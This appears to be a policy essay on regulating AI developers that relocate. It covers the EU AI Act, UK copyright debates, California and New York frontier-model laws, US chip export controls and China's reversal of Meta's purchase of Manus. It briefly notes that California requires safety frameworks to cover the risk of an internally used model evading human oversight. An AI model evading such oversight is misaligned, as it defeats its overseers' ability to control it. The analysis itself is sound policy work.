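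A patent owner usually cannot see inside a foreign factory either. The main trade agreement on intellectual property therefore requires courts, in some cases, to presume that an identical product came from the patented process unless the defendant proves otherwise. A copyright rule could likewise presume that a developer had used a work if its model reproduced long passages from it. The developer is best placed to disprove that presumption because it knows what it used.

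### Britain considers the same step

In January 2025 the House of Lords voted to put a rule much like recital 106 in the main text of a bill. Baroness Kidron, a film director and campaigner for children's rights online, proposed requiring developers with "links with the United Kingdom" to comply with British copyright law wherever they trained their models. The amendment took its definition of those links from the Online Safety Act, so having many British users would have been enough. The government used its majority in the House of Commons to remove the amendment.

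The Lords then tried several times to make developers disclose which works they had used. They failed again, and the bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025. It only required the government to study the economic effects and report on copyright and AI. Ministers had originally preferred an exception with an opt-out, as in the EU, but they dropped this in their March 2026 report without choosing another policy.

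A company that trains AI on copyrighted work in Britain faces a legal risk that it can avoid by renting computers in another country. If it leaves, copyright owners gain nothing and Britain loses the investment. The government could remove the incentive to leave by permitting training at home, or by applying the same conditions to models trained abroad. Getty has asked for transparency rules because even a company with its resources struggled to protect its work without them.

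### What the AI Act asks of foreign developers

Copyright is a small part of the AI Act. Article 2 applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Free models count if the company supplies them in the course of business. The GDPR also covers companies with no European office, but the AI Act requires that the developer supply the model in the EU, so collecting data about Europeans is not enough.

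A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it releases a model there. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its technical documents, keeps a copy for ten years and responds to requests from the Commission's AI Office. If it thinks the provider is breaking the AI Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. These duties go beyond those of a GDPR representative. Developers that publish their models openly don't need an authorised representative unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

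The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and hacking. Some of these duties affect conduct abroad, because the data centre the Singapore company must secure may be in Malaysia.

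The Commission can demand documents, test a model or have outside experts test it, and ask for its source code. It can also tell a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a software company with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €60 million, compared with a maximum of €80 million under the GDPR. An order to withdraw the model would probably worry the company more, since it would lose its European sales for as long as the order lasted.

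The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring into line any models released before the duties began. By early December 2026, the Commission had held its full powers for only four months, too short a time for a contested case to reach a fine. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission investigated X for almost two years before imposing that law's first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025. Its first steps under the AI Act are likely to be requests for information, which it does not have to publish. So far, the Act's influence on foreign developers shows mainly in the code they signed and the documents they have prepared.

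### Models that never leave the company

A developer can use a powerful model for its own research for months before selling it, or never sell it. The model can still be stolen, or cause harm by acting in ways its developers did not intend. The AI Act mostly applies once a model reaches the market. It excludes research and development before that point, and Quintais concludes that models used only internally are largely exempt.

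Recital 97 limits the exemption to internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Suppose the Singapore company uses its best model, A, only internally, to write code and training data for a weaker model, B, which it sells in Europe. The Commission could argue that A is essential to providing B. The company could answer that nobody in the EU has ever used A, so A has never reached the EU market. The Commission's guidelines support a broad reading of "essential", but they do not bind the courts, and the answer again depends largely on a recital.

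B is a simpler case. Its provider must consider risks over the model's whole life, including its development, and the computation used to generate B's training data with A counts towards B's threshold. The Commission can therefore ask about A to understand B. If the company sold no models in Europe, the Act would give the Commission no similar basis for asking, and even the strongest model in the world could be kept in a Singapore data centre without being subject to any of the duties for general-purpose models.

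### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier" model using more than 10^26 operations, whether or not they sell it. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The framework must cover the risk that a model used internally will evade human oversight.

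New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered only frontier models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. Later amendments brought its thresholds and duties close to California's. It takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a developer under the law | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | Training a frontier model, or starting to | A frontier model built, deployed or operated at least partly in New York (2025 text) |
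| Models used only inside the company | Mostly exempt | Covered | Covered, if the model has that link to New York |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 doesn't require the developer or the training to be in California. But a California court needs jurisdiction over the company, and a developer in Singapore with no Californian customers, staff or investors could object that it lacks the necessary contacts with the state. California's leverage over internal models therefore comes mainly from having so many large developers headquartered there. If one of them moved to Singapore, the state would have to rely on the company's sales to Californians. A court might accept those sales as a basis for jurisdiction in a case about the models the company sells, but be less willing to do so in a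 case about a model that never left Singapore.

The US Constitution also limits how far states can burden trade with other states and countries. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California law that bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states. The decision is encouraging for states that want to set conditions on how companies make the models sold there, but it offers less support for rules on models that nobody sells in the state. State laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome.

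### How could a regulator check a foreign training run?

To enforce such rules, a regulator needs to know how much computation a developer used, what data it copied and under what conditions, how it tested the model, and what went wrong. It may also need to know whether the model on sale was derived from an undisclosed model. All the records may be abroad, where the regulator has no power to search.

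The amount of computation is the easiest of these to check. For a typical language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. If a developer says it trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, that implies 4.8 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's threshold. If it really used 15 trillion tokens, the total was 3.6 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

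The regulator could then compare this account with the developer's bills. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, the smaller run would take about 3.3 million chip-hours and the larger one 25 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the developer would have paid about $7 million or $50 million. A difference that large is hard to hide from an auditor who can see the invoices, the electricity use and the cloud provider's records, though hiding it is easier if the developer owns its chips or splits the work between several companies. The regulator could also be suspicious if a supposedly small run produced a model as good as much larger ones.

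Training data is harder to check. A model's output sometimes shows what it was trained on, as when Stable Diffusion produced pictures with distorted Getty watermarks. But a lack of such signs proves little, because a model can learn from a work without reproducing any of it. The AI Act also requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission's template asks large providers to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. That list would probably include a large newspaper but would usually leave out a photographer's small website. Even a listed newspaper could not tell from the summary whether the developer had collected its articles before or after the newspaper opted out.

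Regulators can repeat many safety tests on the finished model, so they need not rely wholly on the developer's results. But to learn what happened during training, such as a break-in or an experiment in which an early version misbehaved, they need logs and accounts from people who were there. Since November 2025 the AI Office has had a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, though an engineer in Singapore may doubt how much either could help her.

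Penalties for false answers would also help, because a false record may be easier to prove than the conduct it hides, as with the accounting rules in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. The Commission can fine a provider for supplying incorrect or misleading information, and SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

Countries have already used access to their markets to inspect foreign businesses. American law treats a drug as adulterated if its manufacturer refuses an inspection, so officials can stop it at the border without proving that the drug itself is defective. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove foreign companies from American stock exchanges if US inspectors could not examine their auditors' work for three years in a row. China had refused such inspections for more than a decade but allowed them in 2022.

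An AI law could copy this rule and refuse a model whose developer will not open its records to an approved auditor. The law would have to require developers to keep those records from the start, because a training run, unlike a drug factory's production, may have ended months before the inspector arrives. The host government could also forbid the disclosure. China's Decree 835, for example, lets officials block foreign data demands that they consider improper. The regulator would then have to decide whether to keep out a model because its developer could not lawfully disclose the records.

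## How do states use chips, technology and people to hold AI firms that move?

A developer that sells nothing in Europe can keep its strongest model in a Singapore data centre, largely beyond the reach of the AI Act. But it still needs advanced chips and skilled engineers to train the model. The United States can withhold the chips, because nearly every factory that makes them uses American machines. China has less control over chips, but in 2026 it undid the sale of an AI company that had moved to Singapore the year before.

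### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with American goods without a licence. The listing left a large gap because it did not stop TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, from making phone chips in Taiwan for Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. HiSilicon designed the chips itself, and they contained too few American parts for US export law to cover them.

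To close the gap, Washington used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with specified US technology. The rule dates from 1959, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, rewrote it for Huawei in 2020. For a single phone chip, it works in four steps:

1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan from HiSilicon's design. Neither company is American, and the chip never enters the United States.
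2. The first test is how TSMC made it. The rule covers the chip if it is the direct product of listed American software or technology, or if essential equipment in the factory is. TSMC used American machines to etch, coat and inspect its chips, so they met this test.
3. The second test is who the chip is for. In May 2020 the rule covered chips that Huawei or its listed affiliates had designed. Huawei could still buy standard chips from other designers, so in August BIS extended the rule to any chip made with the listed technology if Huawei was a party to the deal.
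4. If the chip meets both tests, US law treats its shipment from Taiwan to China much like an export from California, and TSMC needs an American licence. BIS licensed some sales of less advanced chips to Huawei, but not the ones it most wanted.

TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May 2020 and stopped shipping that September. Huawei had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue the year before. But TSMC could not run its factories without American machines, software and spare parts, and about 60% of its revenue came from North America. Other customers soon took up the capacity Huawei had used. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business after losing its supply of chips.

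The rule delayed Huawei but did not stop it. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip from SMIC, a chipmaker in mainland China. Chipmakers also don't always know who will use the chips they make. In 2024 analysts took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a chip that TSMC had made. TSMC had been supplying a matching chip to Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and stopped its shipments. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

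The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since adapted the rule to AI. One version, from October 2022, covers powerful AI chips because of their performance, even if the buyer is not on any list. Another covers listed Chinese designers of such chips. Foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, need a licence to send these designers the chips they designed, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended the method to chipmaking machines. It exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which had similar controls.

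The legal basis for these controls is open to dispute. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to deliver anyway, the European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and Washington gave up within five months. The United States argues that whoever buys an American machine accepts the conditions that come with it. That is reasonable for the machine itself, but less convincing for a chip the machine helped to make, and weaker still for a service that someone sells using the chip. Even so, allies have resisted the current rule less than they resisted the 1982 restrictions. Taiwan did not order TSMC to keep supplying Huawei, and the Netherlands and Japan have mostly negotiated exemptions.

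### Controls that follow the headquarters

The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, depended mainly on where the chips were going. A Chinese company could avoid them by having the chips delivered to a subsidiary in, say, Malaysia.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From 17 November 2023, suppliers needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries, called group D:5 in the regulations, include China, Russia and Iran. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider with a data centre in a third country. The requirement applied if the supplier had "knowledge"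 of who the chips were for.

In January 2025 the Biden administration moved the 2023 requirement for the strongest chips into a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce that system, and some exporters wondered whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that it had not. CM Trade Law, a blog by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so not enforcing the newer rule left it in place.

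These controls did not cover renting chips. BIS had advised in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. A Beijing developer that could not buy 5,000 chips for its Malaysian subsidiary could therefore lawfully rent them from a Malaysian company. Many Chinese companies made similar arrangements. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes how one supplier, the Singapore company Megaspeed, provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia.

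### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The bureau considers applications case by case.

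"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it has about 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s.

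That is a small cluster by the standards of leading developers. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, 760 of them would need about 380 days to reach the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. A Chinese university or start-up could train modest models below the threshold, but a company could not train a leading model in three months.

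Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that several data centres count as one if they are networked to work as one. A developer could perhaps stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. That might be enough to answer customers' questions, but connecting the sites for one large training run could bring them over it. The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a Malaysian operator bought chips for local customers and later rents them to a large Chinese customer, it needs a licence to do so, even if it was not the chips' original buyer. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they risk losing future supplies.

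The rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that somebody will pass them on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) sets out the two main exemptions. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the new country licence if monthly reports are filed. The remote-access rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

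The exemption for American companies matters to a firm thinking of leaving. While the software company was based in California, it could have put its own chips in a Malaysian data centre without a country licence. Now that it has moved to Singapore, it needs one, even if its staff, owners and plans haven't changed. It can probably still rent chips from an American cloud company in Malaysia, since the limits on remote access concern customers from China and the other D:5 countries, but it would then depend on an American supplier, which Washington can regulate directly.

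### Will it stop Chinese developers training abroad?

BIS says the rule will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. Its effect will depend largely on how many licences BIS grants and how well Chinese companies can manage with domestic chips. Existing data centres were still within their 90 days in early December, so nobody could measure the effect yet.

The Megaspeed case gives reason to doubt that enforcement will be quick. American officials suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to a government statement reported by ABC News, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, a month after the department asked it for records. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict the sales. President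 Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, diplomatic concerns caused the delay, and a stricter rule would not have prevented it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, yet BIS will have to enforce it, which hints at tension inside the government.

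Suppliers can also make honest mistakes, because the owner of a data centre may rent to a reseller that rents to a Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen. The exemption for recommendation systems is hard to check too, since a customer can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model. As with FATCA, the system depends on intermediaries looking into their customers, and smaller intermediaries have less to lose if they don't.

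Washington has few direct powers over a Malaysian owner that already has its chips. It can refuse to license the next shipment, but that threatens a company that plans to expand much more than one that plans to run its current chips until they wear out. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. This resembles secondary sanctions, though Malaysia and Singapore have much more trade with the United States to lose than Iran had.

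American policy on chips is also inconsistent. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider licences for selling some powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China itself. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) include testing by an independent laboratory, a cap on sales to China at half the quantity sold in the United States, and checks by the buyer to prevent unauthorised remote access. A Chinese company might therefore get a licence to buy chips at home while its supplier in Malaysia is refused one, perhaps because Washington prefers sales it can count.

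### How China undid the sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as research with little supervision. Xiao Hong founded the company behind it in Beijing in 2022, and engineers there built the early version. A Singapore company followed around 2023. Manus became popular soon after its release in March 2025, and the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round that spring.

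The company moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer. Zhang (2026), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, writes that it took 40 of its 120 employees there and laid off the rest, though according to other accounts, most of the Chinese staff moved. The company had good reason to leave because American rules have restricted investment in Chinese AI companies since January 2025, and investors often want start-ups with Chinese roots to cut ties with China before they invest. Fortune calls Singapore a popular destination for Chinese companies that want to distance themselves from China.

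On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining the American company Meta. Press reports put the price between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. By then Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million. Meta promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would close its operations in China.

China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese law on exports, investment and data. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both lived in Singapore. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, says officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they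 could not leave the country. The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* adds that they could travel within China. According to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, the Wall Street Journal described the restriction as guidance, not a formal ban. The difference may be slight for founders told in Beijing not to leave. The commerce ministry said it knew nothing about the restriction.

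On 27 April the commission published a decision prohibiting the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and ordering the parties to cancel it (Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026)). The one-line statement did not name Meta, which responded that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" (Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026)). Meta had completed the purchase four months earlier (Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026)).

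The parties obeyed, and on 11 August Manus said that it was separating from Meta and would delete data that some users had created since the deal was announced in December (AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026)). By early September it was running independently under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). Tencent, a large Chinese internet company, had reportedly been in talks to become its biggest shareholder. A complete reversal is probably impossible, because Meta can return shares and delete files, but its engineers will still know what they learned about Manus in the months they worked with it.

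### On what basis, and with what hold?

China acted under its rules for reviewing foreign investment, which cover investment in the country "directly or indirectly". Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. Chambers suggests that officials treated the research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as parts of one project, and that this explains the word "project" in the decision. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a Beijing lawyer's account, similarly argues that regulators focused on where the company's technology, staff and data came from rather than on its legal form. Both interpretations are uncertain because the commission gave no reasons and Chinese law allows no appeal.

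Under customary law, China has a fair claim to regulate technology while engineers develop it in China, and perhaps to regulate its transfer abroad. The claim is weaker once the company has left. If the technology's origin is enough to justify jurisdiction, it is hard to say when that jurisdiction ends. Manus had been in Singapore for about half a year when Meta bought it, but the commission's reasoning, as these lawyers reconstruct it, could also apply to a company that had left ten years earlier and rewritten all its code. The United States is poorly placed to object, since under its own direct product rule it treats technology as American long after it has left the country.

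The order was enforceable for other reasons. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) lists three kinds of leverage: the buyer's business in China, the founders' personal and family ties there, and any staff, data or customers the company still has in the country. Meta's apps are not available in China, but Chinese companies that advertise to foreigners provided about $18 billion, or roughly 11%, of its revenue in 2024. Manus cost about a ninth of that $18 billion. Meta would hardly have risked that income for one start-up, even if the chance of losing it was small.

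The founders' position probably mattered at least as much. Chinese officials could not have detained them in Singapore, where China has no enforcement jurisdiction, but the founders went to Beijing when the commission summoned them. Many founders would do the same because they have parents, property or former colleagues in the country. The third kind of leverage was the weakest here, since Manus had closed most of its operations in China.

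Morgan Lewis concludes that enforceability depends on how many such ties remain. A founder with no family in China who sold to a buyer with no Chinese business could probably ignore a similar order. That combination is rare among companies that started in China, but it will become more common if founders respond by leaving earlier, before they have anything regulators would want to review.

The law firm, which advises on such deals, also expects the order to make American investors more cautious. If China can still cancel a relocated company's sale, US officials may decide that the company is still Chinese and apply the investment restrictions it moved to avoid. This is a prediction, but the logic is sound. A company in that position has given up its Chinese customers without gaining reliable access to American money.

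The United States also uses people to hold firms, though more mildly. Since October 2022 it has forbidden Americans to help Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence, even if no American goods are involved. Suppliers withdrew American staff from those factories within days, and some executives of Chinese chip companies had to choose between their jobs and their US citizenship. Jurisdiction based on nationality can therefore continue after a company relocates. The founder who took her software company from California to Singapore is still American, and Congress could forbid her to train certain models there just as it taxes her income there, though it could not easily stop her from giving up her citizenship.

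### Export controls on the models themselves

China used investment review against Manus partly because its export controls did not clearly fit. Morgan Lewis notes that China's list of export-controlled technologies had no entry for AI agents or large language models. The closest entry, from 2020, concerns systems that recommend content to users. Some Chinese lawyers thought this entry covered Manus's methods for learning what users prefer, and Zhou considers export control a serious concern in the case. Investment review let the commission avoid settling that question and undo a completed sale, which export controls do not allow.

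In October 2026 China proposed export controls for AI that reportedly exempt online access to models. If so, a Chinese developer could keep serving foreign customers from servers at home, but might need permission to send the underlying technology abroad, which Manus must have done when it moved. Such a rule would let Beijing act when a company leaves, rather than when a foreign buyer appears. It would also give founders another reason to start companies outside China.

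The United States has tried to control the models too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Trump administration declined to enforce, added the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, to the list of controlled exports. The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A separate direct product rule covered weights produced abroad on controlled American chips, so a company could have needed US permission to move a model from one foreign country to another. The November 2026 rule formally removed the category for weights.

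BIS can still write to a single company and require a licence for a particular product, as it did with Nvidia's chips in 2022. But an export control would not cover most sales of AI, because BIS has generally held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server, and cannot download it, has received no export. American and Chinese officials thus seem to make much the same distinction, and the London court in Getty's case also distinguished downloading a model from using it remotely. A control on weights would therefore affect the software company mainly when it copied its model to Singapore. The company could avoid the control by leaving the model on servers in California, where an American court could reach it with an ordinary order.

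### Compared with power over customers

A state can use market access as leverage over firms that want to sell there, but if it controls supplies or people, it can also reach firms that don't want to sell there.

| | Customers | Chips | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state can do | Close its market | Refuse licences to buy or rent chips | Forbid citizens to help the firm, or keep people from leaving |
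| Who can do it | Countries with large markets | Mainly the United States, with Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan | The countries that founders and engineers come from |
| Models the firm never sells | Mostly out of reach | Within reach before training | Within reach if key staff are |
| Ways round it | Sell elsewhere | Domestic chips, front companies, small clusters | Hire abroad, change citizenship, stay away |

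Of the three, chip controls best suit a government that worries about what a developer does before it sells anything, because they apply before training starts. They are also crude, since an American official can refuse the Singapore company 20,000 chips but cannot use the refusal to improve how it tests a model it has already trained. A licence could in principle carry conditions about safety tests, just as the January licences carry conditions about remote access. So far the conditions have covered who gets the chips, not what developers do with them. The EU's market rules cover testing and reporting in much more detail.

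These forms of pressure also hurt different people. The United States put pressure on ByteDance, the Chinese company that owned the video app TikTok, by threatening its access to American customers. Washington first ordered ByteDance to sell the American business in August 2020, and Congress threatened in 2024 to shut the app out of the country. A new company with mostly American investors did not take over until January 2026, leaving ByteDance with less than 20%. One reason for the delay was surely that about 170 million Americans used TikTok and many did not want to lose it. When China cancelled the sale of Manus, no Chinese user lost anything, because Manus had already left the Chinese market. The order hurt Meta, the founders and their investors, and Manus was running independently again little more than four months later.

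Pressure on people eventually drives some founders away. If they learn that officials may keep them in the country after a trip home, some will stop visiting, and others will register their next company abroad before they write any code. Pressure on supplies similarly pushes buyers toward other suppliers. After losing access to TSMC, Huawei turned to Chinese factories, and it now sells AI chips to Chinese developers that American rules bar from buying Nvidia's best. Huawei's chips are still slower and scarcer than Nvidia's, so the American controls continue to hurt, but Washington loses leverage as Huawei's chips improve.

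## Would an AI developer obey, make a separate version or leave the market?

Few governments can withhold advanced chips, so most can influence a foreign developer only through its customers. A developer that dislikes the EU's rules can obey them everywhere, obey them only in Europe, stop selling there, or keep selling there and break them. If it obeys them everywhere, its customers in Brazil and Japan also get a model built to rules that their own parliaments never passed.

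### The Brussels effect

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European rules through companies' own decisions. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, uses the iPhone as an example. After the EU required USB-C ports, Apple fitted them to new iPhones worldwide, although it could have kept its Lightning port outside the EU.

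Bradford gives five conditions for companies to follow one market's rules worldwide, and AI meets some better than others. One is that the market must be so large that companies won't give it up. The EU, with about 450 million people, meets this condition in most industries, but an AI developer will look at how much of its own profit comes from there.

The regulator also needs the staff, expertise and powers to enforce its rules. The European Commission has strong powers over general-purpose models, but its AI Office had only about 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on other things. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The Commission can hire outside experts, but it will often struggle to contradict a developer on a technical question.

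Bradford's next condition is that the rules be strict. A company that meets the strictest standard also meets the laxer ones, as long as they all limit the same thing, such as the amount of lead in a toy. AI laws often regulate different things. California's law covers models that developers use only internally, while the EU mostly exempts them. China's requires chatbots to follow its political censorship, and complying with EU law doesn't help a developer do that.

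The regulated activity must also be unable to move out of the jurisdiction, which Bradford calls inelasticity. A rule based on where the customer lives meets this condition because consumers will not move abroad to use a different chatbot. A rule based on where the developer trains its model fails it because training can be done elsewhere, as Getty found when it sued Stability AI in London.

Finally, making different versions for different markets must be impossible or not worth the cost, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility. Whether an AI rule meets it depends mainly on whether the rule covers what the model produces or how the developer trains it.

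### Rules on outputs and rules on training

Suppose the EU forbids chatbots from making realistic pictures of living people without their consent. A developer can add a filter that checks requests from Europe and leave its service unchanged elsewhere, much as Google shows different search results in Paris and New York. Labels, warnings and age checks can also differ by country. Rules that developers can meet this way protect Europeans but have little effect abroad.

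A rule on training data is harder to confine to one market. A developer that must leave out a Paris newspaper's articles cannot easily train on them and then remove their influence for European customers. It would have to train two models or sell everyone a model trained without the articles. Rules on the security of model weights also tend to apply everywhere, because data centres in several countries hold copies of the same weights and a thief needs only one copy.

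But not every rule about development has this effect. If the EU requires safety tests before release, the developer can sell the model in the United States while it completes the tests for Europe, so it needs two release dates but only one model. It could also keep selling Europeans last year's model, which already complies. That is probably the cheapest separate version, though customers quickly lose interest in old models when better ones appear every few months.

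A government that wants to keep children away from pornography, for example, can accept a separate version for its own territory, but this would not protect Europe from a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. An attacker could use the American version and release the weapon in Europe. A government with that concern needs a rule that changes the model in every market, and the developer will then weigh its European sales against the rule's effect on its business everywhere.

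### When does leaving pay?

A developer that cares only about profit should obey if leaving the market would cost it more than compliance plus the worldwide profit lost to delay. Suppose a company makes $20 billion a year in profit, 20% of it in the regulating market. Leaving would cost it $4 billion a year. If compliance costs $1 billion, the company will leave once delay costs it more than $3 billion, or 15% of its worldwide profit. If each week of delay costs 1% of annual profit, it will accept up to 15 weeks.

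Now suppose the company can make a separate version for an extra $0.5 billion a year. It still pays the $1 billion for compliance, but the delay affects only the $4 billion it earns in the regulating market. If delay costs a share *d* of profit wherever it occurs, the annual costs in billions of dollars are:

- 1 + 20*d* to obey everywhere
- 1.5 + 4*d* to make a separate version
- 4 to leave

| Profit lost through delay (*d*) | Obey everywhere | Separate version | Leave | Cheapest choice |
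|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.4 billion | $1.6 billion | $4 billion | Obey everywhere |
| 10% | $3 billion | $1.9 billion | $4 billion | Separate version |
| 20% | $5 billion | $2.3 billion | $4 billion | Separate version |
| 70% | $15 billion | $4.3 billion | $4 billion | Leave |

The company obeys everywhere only if delay costs less than about 3% of its profit, and leaves only if delay costs more than 62.5%. The option of a separate version makes it much less likely to leave, but also less likely to change what it sells to the rest of the world. If delay costs 10% of profit, a company without that option would obey everywhere, while one with it would change only what it sells in Europe.

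A rule on training can make a separate version too expensive. If that version needs its own training run, costing more than $3 billion a year, leaving the market is cheaper even without any delay. The company then has to choose between obeying everywhere and leaving, and the threshold is again 15%.

This comparison assumes that the company does not break the rule. The AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for this company. If delay cost 5% of profit, obeying everywhere would cost $2 billion a year and a separate version would cost $1.7 billion, so one fine would be cheaper than either. But the Commission could fine the company again, and an order to withdraw the model would put all $4 billion at risk.

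Delay is the hardest part of the sum to estimate. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that well-designed rules can speed up development, because companies waste less effort when they know what the law requires. If he is right, *d* may be close to zero. But he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Those findings may not apply to AI developers, because a carmaker that redesigns an engine over several years does not face the same risk that a rival will release a better product next month.

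How much a developer loses by delaying a release also depends on what its competitors do. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns investors that tighter rules in Western countries could let developers elsewhere innovate and grow faster. If all the main developers had to wait, each would lose much less, because customers would have no newer model to switch to. This is one reason for several markets to act together.

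### How much do developers earn in Europe?

Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the American public, lists revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter alone. The invented developer's $50 billion in annual revenue is therefore realistic.

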